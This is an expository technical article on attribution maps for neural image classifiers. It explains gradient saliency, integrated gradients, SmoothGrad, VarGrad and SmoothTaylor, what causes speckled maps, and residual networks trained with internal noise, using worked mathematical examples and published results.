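# Adding noise inside neural networks to smooth attribution maps, and how the sharpness of the maps is measured

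## What is an attribution map, and why does it often look noisy?

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For a network that labels photographs, the map usually has one score per pixel, and people view it as a heatmap. Engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something else in the photograph. Many maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem unrelated to the label. One proposed remedy is to add small random perturbations to the network's internal representations, usually during training, in the hope of producing cleaner maps. Whether that is a good idea depends on what causes the speckle and what "cleaner" means.

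### The gradient as a map

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a class score $S_c(x)$, or logit, for each class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $x$ is a list of partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes and the others stay fixed.

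Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into the saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights:

$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

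The saliency map is the absolute value of $w$. In a color image, each pixel takes the largest absolute value among its color channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, and the bright pixels are the ones where a small change affects the score most. The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and his co-authors combined them with color segmentation to locate objects in the 2013 challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They reached a top-5 error of 46.4% without training on any object locations, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had full supervision.

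A gradient describes a function only very close to one input, so it can miss an input's contribution where the score has leveled off, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, the rectifier found in many image networks, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give $x$ no credit for the output, even though $x$ alone produced it.

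### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors designed integrated gradients (IG) to get around it. The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the image contains. For photographs they suggest a black image. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

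$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, typically the class score, and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the input differs from the baseline by 2, so the attribution of $x$ is their product, 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

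The numbers match because IG satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the gradient components, each multiplied by its feature's step, add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line.

For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The points on the path are then $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$.

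- For $x_1$ the derivative is $2x_1x_2 = 6\alpha^2$. Its average over the path is 2, and multiplying by the difference of 1 gives an attribution of 2.
- For $x_2$ the derivative is $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the difference of 3 gives an attribution of 1.

The attributions sum to 3, which equals $F(1,3) - F(0,0)$. The saliency map at the same input is $(6, 1)$. It ranks the two features in the same order, but with a ratio of six to one instead of two to one, and its entries do not sum to a meaningful quantity.

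Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the total change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the same baseline and input, IG attributes the entire change to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, attributes half to each feature. It averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

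The choice of baseline also affects the map. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that with a black baseline, a dark pixel can never receive a high attribution, because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is close to zero. They add that a black image is an outlier for most trained networks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying gradients by pixel values can also add edges from the photograph that were not in the gradient map.

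Two methods related to IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, often appear in the same experiments. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. It passes the differences back layer by layer, so that the contributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to combine Shapley values for the network's small components into values for the whole network.

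### Where the speckle may come from

Computing a saliency map twice for the same network and image highlights the same pixels both times, so the speckle is not random like static. The term "map noise" therefore describes how the map looks, and researchers disagree about what causes the speckle.

Smilkov and his co-authors conjectured that the derivatives of the class score fluctuate sharply at small scales. To illustrate this, they gradually added a fixed perturbation to one image, too faint for a person to notice, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified the image correctly throughout, but the derivatives changed by amounts that were large compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient. The example covers only one pixel of one image, and they called their case a plausibility argument. The conjecture motivated SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many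 noisy copies of an image.

The structure of a ReLU network gives reason to expect such swings. The network is piecewise linear, so its units divide the space of images into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the borders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a small step across a border can change a map abruptly while the prediction hardly changes. Shrikumar and her co-authors give the example of a single ReLU unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. The product of gradient and input is zero just below $x = 10$ and a little over 10 just above it, although the output there is still close to zero.

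In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how quickly the gradients at two different inputs become uncorrelated as a network gets deeper. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. When the weights are random, distinct paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two gradients is the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. For what Balduzzi and colleagues call a typical pair of inputs, half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. The inputs therefore share half of their active units at every layer, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

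They first checked this on toy networks that map one number to one number, with 200 units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient as a function of the input looked like a random walk, and with 24 layers it looked like white noise. Residual networks, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. With batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, their correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$. At 100 layers, with the residual branches scaled down to a tenth, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7, while a plain network's is indistinguishable from zero. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, followed the same pattern.

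This explanation of speckled maps has gaps. The analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and his co-authors expect shattering to decrease during training. It also concerns typical pairs of inputs, which need not be close together. More importantly, the theorem compares gradients at two inputs, whereas speckle is variation between neighboring pixels in the map for one input. Either can occur without the other. For example, if a score depends only on the sum of all pixel values, its gradient is the same at every pixel, even if that gradient changes sharply from one image to the next. Goh and his co-authors say only that the scattered pixels in IG maps "may" reflect shattering.

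The kinks in ReLU can't fully explain the noise either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that modern architectures typically use smooth activation functions, which have continuous gradients. Its method made maps more stable by about as much on smooth networks as on ReLU-based ones, which suggests that the smooth networks had a similar amount of instability to remove.

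At least one cause acts on neighboring pixels directly. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so during backpropagation the gradient reaches only that position. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in gradients after such layers, and a jump in fine spatial detail at each one. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the spatial-frequency spectrum. Because this experiment changed the network itself, it is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two plots, but max-pooling accounts for only part of the noise.

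In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) criticized the field for building many methods on untested explanations of the noise. They proposed that the noise arises because a network does not filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. Background features have positive values often enough to pass through the ReLU units, and wherever they do, the gradient can be nonzero.

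Kim and his co-authors ran two experiments on CIFAR-10. In the first, they covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy did not change significantly. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the saliency maps were nonzero on it. In the second, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off internal activations step by step, either on the object or on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the margin of the correct class more. Feature maps from inside the network seemed to show object and background features passing through about equally often. The hypothesis depends heavily on this last observation, but they made it by eye and left the measurement to future work.

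The patch experiment shows less than it seems to. In the quantitative version, every image had the same patch, so nothing in training pushed the gradient there toward zero, and changing those pixels would change the score. The map is therefore correct about the function, although it is misleading about which pixels matter for the task. Kim and his co-authors call such a map untruthful, which is fair only if a map is supposed to show what is relevant to the class.

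**Saturated stretches of the path.** The remaining cause is specific to IG and is the best measured. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether IG captures the part of the path where the output rises, as intended. For each image, they found the point on the path where the class score had completed 90% of its rise, then computed IG separately for the stretch before it and the saturated stretch after it. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet images with a baseline of zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for two maps that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

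| Network | Point on the path where 90% of the rise is complete | Size of the saturated part relative to the rising part | Similarity of full IG to the saturated part | Similarity of full IG to the rising part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

By completeness, the attributions from the saturated stretch sum to only a tenth of the total change in output. Yet their map is about 1.7 to 2.5 times the size of the map from the other stretch, so it must consist largely of positive and negative scores that cancel in the sum but show up as speckle on a heatmap. Moving the cut to 99% of the rise still left the saturated part larger in two of the three networks. The maps from the saturated stretch looked noisier in the examples that Miglani and his co-authors show, and they changed more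 when the input changed slightly.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) explains this noise geometrically. Where the output is flat along the path, the gradient has almost no component in the direction of the path, but it can still have a large component perpendicular to it. In the paper's example, the slope along the path is close to zero from $\alpha = 0.3$ onward, while the gradient itself stays large. The perpendicular components accumulate over the path because gradients at different points on it tend to point in similar directions. An ordinary saliency map has the same problem, since it uses the gradient at the end of the path, which is usually well inside the saturated region.

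### Perhaps the speckle is accurate

Smilkov and his co-authors also raised the possibility at the outset that the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this idea most fully in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that a grainy gradient reflects a network that relies on high-frequency information, meaning that its output changes sharply with small changes in the input.

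To test the idea, they trained networks that were identical except for the activation function, which ranged from a heavily smoothed ReLU to nearly the ordinary one. They scored each saliency map by its expected frequency, the power-weighted average of its spatial frequencies, which is higher for grainier maps. Across three datasets, one of them at two resolutions, and ten random seeds for each, sharper activation functions gave grainier maps on average. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency of the plain gradient, with no smoothing applied to the map itself, was 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a smoothed one, in the paper's units.

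They also prove a theorem that fills a gap in the shattering account. In data such as images, where nearby pixels are strongly correlated, sharp changes in the function appear as fine spatial detail in its gradient. The proof approximates networks by kernel methods, and they advise caution about applying it to real networks. They also found that depth had little effect on how quickly the fine detail fell off, which fits poorly with the shattering account because Balduzzi's theorem attributes shattering to depth. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since the networks here were trained, unlike those in Balduzzi's theorem.

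The experiment shows that the grain is a property of the function the network computes, but not that the network needs it to classify well. The phrase "relies on" could mean either. If a smoothed network can match a ReLU network's accuracy, then the sharp changes are real features of the ReLU network but unnecessary for the task, much like the nonzero gradient on Kim's patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or a limitation of the method. Saturation gives good reason to blame the method for part of the noise in IG maps. For plain saliency maps, which are exact gradients, the evidence leans toward the noise accurately showing sharp changes in the function, which users mostly do not want to know about.

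### Stable, smooth and sharp

*On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (Jha, Ewetz and colleagues, 2021) describes the maps of networks with internal noise as "less noisy, visually sharper, and quantitatively more robust." These are three different properties, and they do not always occur together.

A map is stable if it changes little when the input changes a little. Miglani and his co-authors measure this with a sensitivity score, where $A(x)$ is the map for input $x$ and $\delta$ is a perturbation of size at most $r$:

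$$\mathrm{Sens}(A, x) = \frac{\max_{\|\delta\| \le r}\|A(x+\delta) - A(x)\|}{\|A(x)\|}$$

A lower score means a more stable map. A map is spatially smooth if neighboring pixels have similar values. Goh and his co-authors measure smoothness with average total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels divided by the number of pixels. A map is visually sharp if an object stands out clearly against a quiet background, but there is no agreed formula for this impression.

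The example below uses a strip of six pixels, with an object on pixels 2 and 3, and three score functions. Each map is the saliency map, computed exactly.

| Score function | Map | Sensitivity score | Sum of differences between neighbors | Does the object stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_3 + x_5$ | 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 5 | No |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_6 - 3)$, with the pixels summing to just over 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
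| $\max(x_2 + x_3,\ x_4 + x_5)$, with the first sum barely ahead | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1.41 | 2 | Yes |

The alternating map is all speckle, but it is perfectly stable because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. The uniform map is perfectly smooth, but a tiny darkening of the image turns it to all zeros. Most people would choose the map that picks out the object, but it is the least stable of the three. A tiny change in the input moves its bright region to pixels 4 and 5, while the score hardly changes. Sharpness and spatial smoothness also conflict to some extent, because a crisp outline is a large difference between neighboring pixels. Blurring the map would lower the total variation but also weaken the outline.

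This also happens with real maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measured sensitivity on 184 images for three gradient-based methods and for constant maps that ignore the image. The gradient methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, while the constant maps scored 0.00, the best possible score.

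## What does averaging over noisy inputs do to a map?

The simplest way to clean a map with noise is to put the noise on the image and leave the network alone. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. It then computes an attribution map for every copy and averages the maps. For saliency, with $n$ copies and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

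$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each copy requires one backward pass. Smilkov and his co-authors tried the method on Inception-v3 and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On ImageNet photographs, a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values seemed to give the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Others have kept to these settings. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025.

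The evidence that SmoothGrad sharpens maps is visual. Smilkov and his co-authors inspected a random sample of 200 images and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain saliency or IG maps, with highlights that stayed on the object. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they could not explain why. They also found that display choices matter a great deal, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look almost black unless the software caps the top 1% of values.

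The same procedure works with other attribution methods. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, calls it a noise tunnel and can apply it to IG or any other method in the library. The defaults are five noisy copies and a standard deviation of 1.0, in the input's units. With the usual ImageNet normalization, 1.0 is about 21% of the range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, it is the entire range, and the noise would obscure the photograph.

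### The average is the gradient of a blurred score

With enough copies, the SmoothGrad map converges to the exact gradient of a different function. Write $f$ for the class score, and let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the average score of all the noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)] = \int f(x+\epsilon)\,p_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density, so $f_\sigma$ is the score function blurred by a Gaussian. Moving $x$ slightly moves every copy by the same amount. The rate at which the average score changes is therefore the average of the rates at which the copies' scores change:

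$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\epsilon)\,p_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. Swapping the derivative and the integral is valid if $f$ is continuous and its gradient does not grow too fast, and ReLU networks meet both conditions. Their kinks, where the gradient is undefined, don't affect the integral because a noisy copy of the input has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

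A function of one variable shows the effect. Let $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$, a straight line with a faint ripple. Its derivative is $1 + 2\cos(40x)$, so a ripple only 0.05 high makes the slope swing between −1 and 3. Gaussian noise multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $\exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $k = 40$, the factor is $\exp(-2)$, or about 0.135. The blurred function's derivative is

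$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 2e^{-2}\cos(40x) \approx 1 + 0.27\cos(40x)$$

The slope of 1 survives intact, and the ripple around it shrinks from 2 to 0.27. Slower waves lose much less:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share left of a wave of frequency 40 | Share left of a wave of frequency 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.025 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 92% |

More noise removes more of the rapid variation, but eventually it also removes slower variation that a user may care about, and the averaged score moves further from the one the network computes.

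This blur averages gradients over nearby images, not over neighboring pixels of the map. For the score $x_1 + x_3 + x_5$ on the six-pixel strip, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns the alternating map 1 0 1 0 1 0 unchanged. For $\max(x_2 + x_3,\ x_4 + x_5)$ with the first sum barely larger, each sum is the larger one in about half the noisy copies, so the map changes from 0 1 1 0 0 0 to roughly 0 ½ ½ ½ ½ 0. The new map is far more stable under small changes to the input, but the object on pixels 2 and 3 no longer stands out. In photographs, a map that is more stable across similar images also tends to be smoother across its pixels, if Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that sharp changes in the function appear as fine detail in the gradient.

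Blurring the finished map, by contrast, mixes neighboring pixels directly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two operations on a test of how well maps locate objects in a grid of images. Blurring worked better than SmoothGrad in nearly every case and needed only one map per image, but it let attribution leak into neighboring cells of the grid.

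Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved the blur identity for SmoothGrad and drew a guarantee of stability from it. If the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, then for any two images $x$ and $y$

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x - y\|$$

The plain gradient of a ReLU network has no such bound because it jumps at the borders between linear regions. The theorem covers class probabilities, where $F = 1$, but not logits, which have no upper limit. For the logits of a ReLU network, the smoothed gradient has a similar bound because the plain gradient takes only finitely many values. Wang and his co-authors also attacked the maps by searching for small changes to an image that would alter its map but not the predicted class. On most measures, SmoothGrad maps were more robust to these attacks than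 saliency or IG maps.

### Averaging absolute values is a different operation

The identity holds only if the average keeps the signs of the gradients. Many saliency maps use absolute values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that averaging those no longer gives the gradient of any smoothed model.

Averaging signed gradients can give a very different result from averaging their absolute values. The ripple alone, $f(x) = 0.05\sin(40x)$, can stand in for a background pixel whose gradient fluctuates around zero. With noise of 0.05, the signed average lies between −0.27 and 0.27. The average of the absolute values is about 1.27 at every $x$, because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. A map made from absolute values therefore looks smoother because the fluctuations even out, but its background stays bright.

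Users can average absolute values without realizing it. Captum's saliency method returns absolute values by default, so a noise tunnel around it averages those unless the user turns that option off.

### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, which seems to contradict the identity. They wrote the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and averaged over the noise. The odd powers of the noise cancel because a Gaussian is symmetric. For a function of one variable with derivative $M$, what remains is

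$$\hat{M}(x) \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

Seo and his co-authors reasoned that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, this formula would contain a term for the smoothing. They found only the original gradient and a series of higher derivatives.

But the series of higher derivatives is the smoothing. In the example above, differentiating the ripple twice multiplies it by −1,600, and $\sigma^2/2$ is 0.00125, so the first correction is −2 times the ripple. The full series multiplies the ripple by

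$$1 - 2 + 2 - \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - \dots = e^{-2}$$

Adding the terms one at a time gives a ripple of 2, −2, 2, −0.67, 0.67, 0.13, 0.31 and 0.26, which settles at 0.27. No single term resembles smoothing, and the first correction only flips the ripple's sign. Where the series converges, it gives the same result as the blur identity.

The theorem may not apply to real networks. It assumes a score that is differentiable many times, a large number of copies, and a closed ball around the image that contains all of them. The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so as the number of copies grows, some will eventually fall outside any fixed ball.

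ReLU is a bigger difficulty for the series. At $x = 0.01$, the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 1. Noise of 0.05 pushes 42% of the copies below zero, where the gradient is 0, so SmoothGrad returns 0.58. The series still gives 1, because every higher derivative at $x$ is 0. All of the smoothing comes from the kink at zero, which doesn't affect the derivatives at $x$.

Seo and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but reply that networks can approximate smooth functions closely. That reply is inadequate because two functions with nearly equal values can have very different derivatives, as the faint ripple shows. They did not test the formula numerically, because computing the higher derivatives for an image is intractable.

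### VarGrad

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defined VarGrad as the variance of the noisy maps at each pixel, in place of their mean. The second conclusion in Seo's paper is that VarGrad is independent of the gradient.

In a narrow sense this is right. Adding a linear function to the score shifts the gradient of every copy by the same amount, and a shift does not affect a variance. In the ripple example VarGrad is about 2 whether the underlying slope is 1 or 100. For $x_1 + x_3 + x_5$ it is zero at all six pixels, although three of them determine the score completely. (The published formula also leaves out some covariances, such as the one between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^3$, but the missing terms contain only higher derivatives too, so the conclusion survives.)

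VarGrad measures how much the signed gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, which is the variation that SmoothGrad averages away. Seo et al. therefore go too far in saying that VarGrad is unrelated to the saliency map. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map marks an unstable gradient, but not necessarily an important feature.

VarGrad maps look particularly sparse in the examples that Seo and his co-authors show, probably in part because variance squares the fluctuations in the gradient. A pixel whose gradient fluctuates ten times as much as another's gets a hundred times the score, so the weaker pixels look faint. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared maps with the image regions known to be relevant and found that VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad.

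### Random error from a limited number of copies

The identity describes an average over infinitely many copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) accordingly uses separate symbols for the expected map and the average that a user computes. The difference between them is random error, which is easy to quantify. Suppose the gradient at one pixel has standard deviation $s$ across the noisy copies. The copies are independent, so the variance of their mean is $s^2/n$ and the typical error is

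$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The quantity $s^2$ is the pixel's VarGrad score, so the pixels with the least stable gradients also have the largest errors. In the ripple example $s$ is about 1.4:

| Copies | Typical random error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many copies. With 50 copies, the error is 0.20, not much smaller than the 0.27 of ripple that remains after the blur. With five copies, Captum's default, the error is more than twice that ripple. Neighboring pixels generally have different errors, so the errors add speckle to the map. Unlike the speckle in a plain saliency map, this speckle is random and changes whenever the user draws new noise.

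Maps seem to stop improving at around 50 copies because, by the square-root law, each further copy reduces the error less than the one before. Some error can still remain at that point. In the CLEVR-XAI experiments, SmoothGrad scored best with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05, and the results depended strongly on both settings.

In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) also saw maps settle at around 50 to 70 copies, but in their example some speckle remained at 100. They attribute this to copies that are no longer valid images. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, which shrinks as the pixel's value approaches either end of the range, so a completely black pixel gets no noise.

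Invalid pixel values are a weakness of SmoothGrad, but the 12.62% figure does not show that they cause the remaining speckle. Zhou and his co-authors define this "inherent noise" as the probability that a pixel value leaves the valid range, which does not measure how much such values disturb the map. The speckle could equally be random error, or variation too slow for the blur to remove. The gradient of the blurred score may also be uneven from pixel to pixel, as it is for the alternating strip.

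### SmoothTaylor, between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

IG multiplies gradients by the distance from a baseline, and SmoothGrad averages gradients near the image. Goh and colleagues designed SmoothTaylor to do both. They start from a first-order Taylor approximation of the score at $x$, expanded around another point $z$, which they call a root:

$$f(x) \approx f(z) + \nabla f(z) \cdot (x - z)$$

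The dot product adds up one term per pixel, and each term serves as that pixel's attribution. Because it is unclear which root to use, they draw $R$ of them and average:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\right)\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

The roots replace IG's fixed baseline and straight path. When the roots are noisy copies of the image, $z = x + \epsilon$, the method is a special case of SmoothGrad that averages the product of gradient and noise. Goh and his co-authors say it "loosely" satisfies completeness. The attributions sum approximately to the difference between the score at $x$ and the average score at the roots, but Goh and his co-authors choose roots for which that difference is close to zero.

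Gaussian roots have an odd consequence. The factor $x_i - z_i$ is $-\epsilon_i$, which is positive as often as negative. If the score is linear, the gradient is constant and the attributions average to zero for every pixel, however important. For a general score, integration by parts gives the limit with many roots:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) \to -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

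SmoothTaylor therefore measures the curvature of the blurred score along each pixel, rather than its slope as SmoothGrad does. In the ripple example, SmoothTaylor removes the slope of 1 and leaves only a trace of the ripple.

Even so, the method did well in the experiments. Goh and his co-authors took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the patches that each map ranked highest with random pixels, and tracked how quickly the score fell. The table gives the area under the resulting score curve for one network, DenseNet-121. A lower value means the pixels ranked highest by the map mattered more to the score. SmoothTaylor used 100 roots throughout, and $\sigma$ is in units of normalized pixel values.

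| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 23.63 |
| IG, averaged over 20 random-noise baselines | 21.43 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.0001$ | 23.45 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 22.03 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 21.25 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 1$ | 21.88 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 2$ | 23.54 |

Most of the advantage over standard IG vanishes once IG drops its black baseline. SmoothTaylor's maps were also smoother by the total-variation measure.

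Goh and his co-authors attribute the poor result at very low noise to the roots staying in the same linear region of the ReLU network as the image. The gradient is constant there, so there is no variation for averaging to cancel. The problem is worse for SmoothTaylor, because its expected map within a linear region is zero and the computed map consists of random error scaled by the gradient. With too much noise, the roots are so far from the image that the Taylor approximation fails.

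The best noise level depends on the image, so they also searched for the best $\sigma$ for each one, which lowered the area to 19.55. Some improvement was bound to appear because the search minimized the same area they reported.

### Noise added during training

Smilkov and his co-authors also added noise to the training images, a long-established way to reduce overfitting, and then computed maps from the trained networks. For both the digit network and Inception, the maps looked cleaner than those of networks trained without noise. Using noisy training and SmoothGrad together gave more coherent maps than using either alone or neither. As with their other results, they judged the maps by eye from a set of example images.

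SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the score and leaves the network that makes the predictions as rough as before. Training with noise changes the network itself, so a single backward pass can produce a cleaner map, and that map is the exact gradient of the network in use. However, this requires retraining, and the cleaner map describes the retrained network rather than the one the user originally wanted to explain.

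## How is noise put inside a network during training?

During training, noise can be added to the activations that each layer passes to the next, as well as to the image. Jha and colleagues did this in 2021 with residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. Their training procedure is simple, but they describe it with stochastic differential equations, which idealize what they ran.

### A residual block as a step of a differential equation

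Each block of a residual network computes a correction and adds it to the block's input:

$$X(i+1) = X(i) + R(X(i), W(i))$$

Here $X(i)$ is the list of activations entering block $i$, $W(i)$ is the block's weights, and $R$ is the correction, which usually comes from two or three convolutional layers.

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, has the same form. To follow $dX/dt = G(X, t)$, it moves forward in small steps of length $\Delta t$:

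$$X(t + \Delta t) = X(t) + \Delta t\,G(X(t), t)$$

The two formulas match if $R = \Delta t\,G$. A network with $N$ blocks then covers the time from 0 to 1 in $N$ steps, with time representing depth. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) built the limiting case, now known as a neural ODE, in which a neural network computes $G$ and a numerical solver replaces the stack of blocks.

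For example, let $G(X) = X$ and start from 1. The exact solution at time 1 is $e$, or about 2.718. Four blocks that each add a quarter of their input give 2.441, and a hundred blocks that each add a hundredth give 2.705.

Real residual networks only loosely approximate a differential equation. For a close match, the corrections have to shrink as the number of blocks grows, and neighboring blocks need similar weights. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives an example in which block $n$ adds $\theta_n^2/N$ and the weight $\theta_n$ alternates between 1 and −1. Starting from 0, the network's output is 1. If the weight instead moves smoothly between the same two values, as in a differential equation, it is near neither of them most of the time, so the solution ends at 1/3, and adding more blocks doesn't reduce the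 difference.

They also tried and failed to train a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with a method that recovers each block's input by running the equation backward. Two of the three networks in Jha's experiments are variants of ResNet-101. A neural ODE also keeps the number of activations constant, whereas ResNet-50 changes it several times between input and output. The differential equation is therefore a useful analogy for these networks, but a theorem about the equation does not automatically hold for them.

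### Adding the noise

A stochastic residual network adds a random term to every block:

$$X(i+1) = X(i) + R(X(i), W(i)) + N(i)$$

Each forward pass draws new values for $N(i)$. Backpropagation treats these values as constants, so the rest of training is unchanged. Over many passes, training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss under noise. The diagram in Jha et al. shows the noise being added to the sum just before the block's final ReLU.

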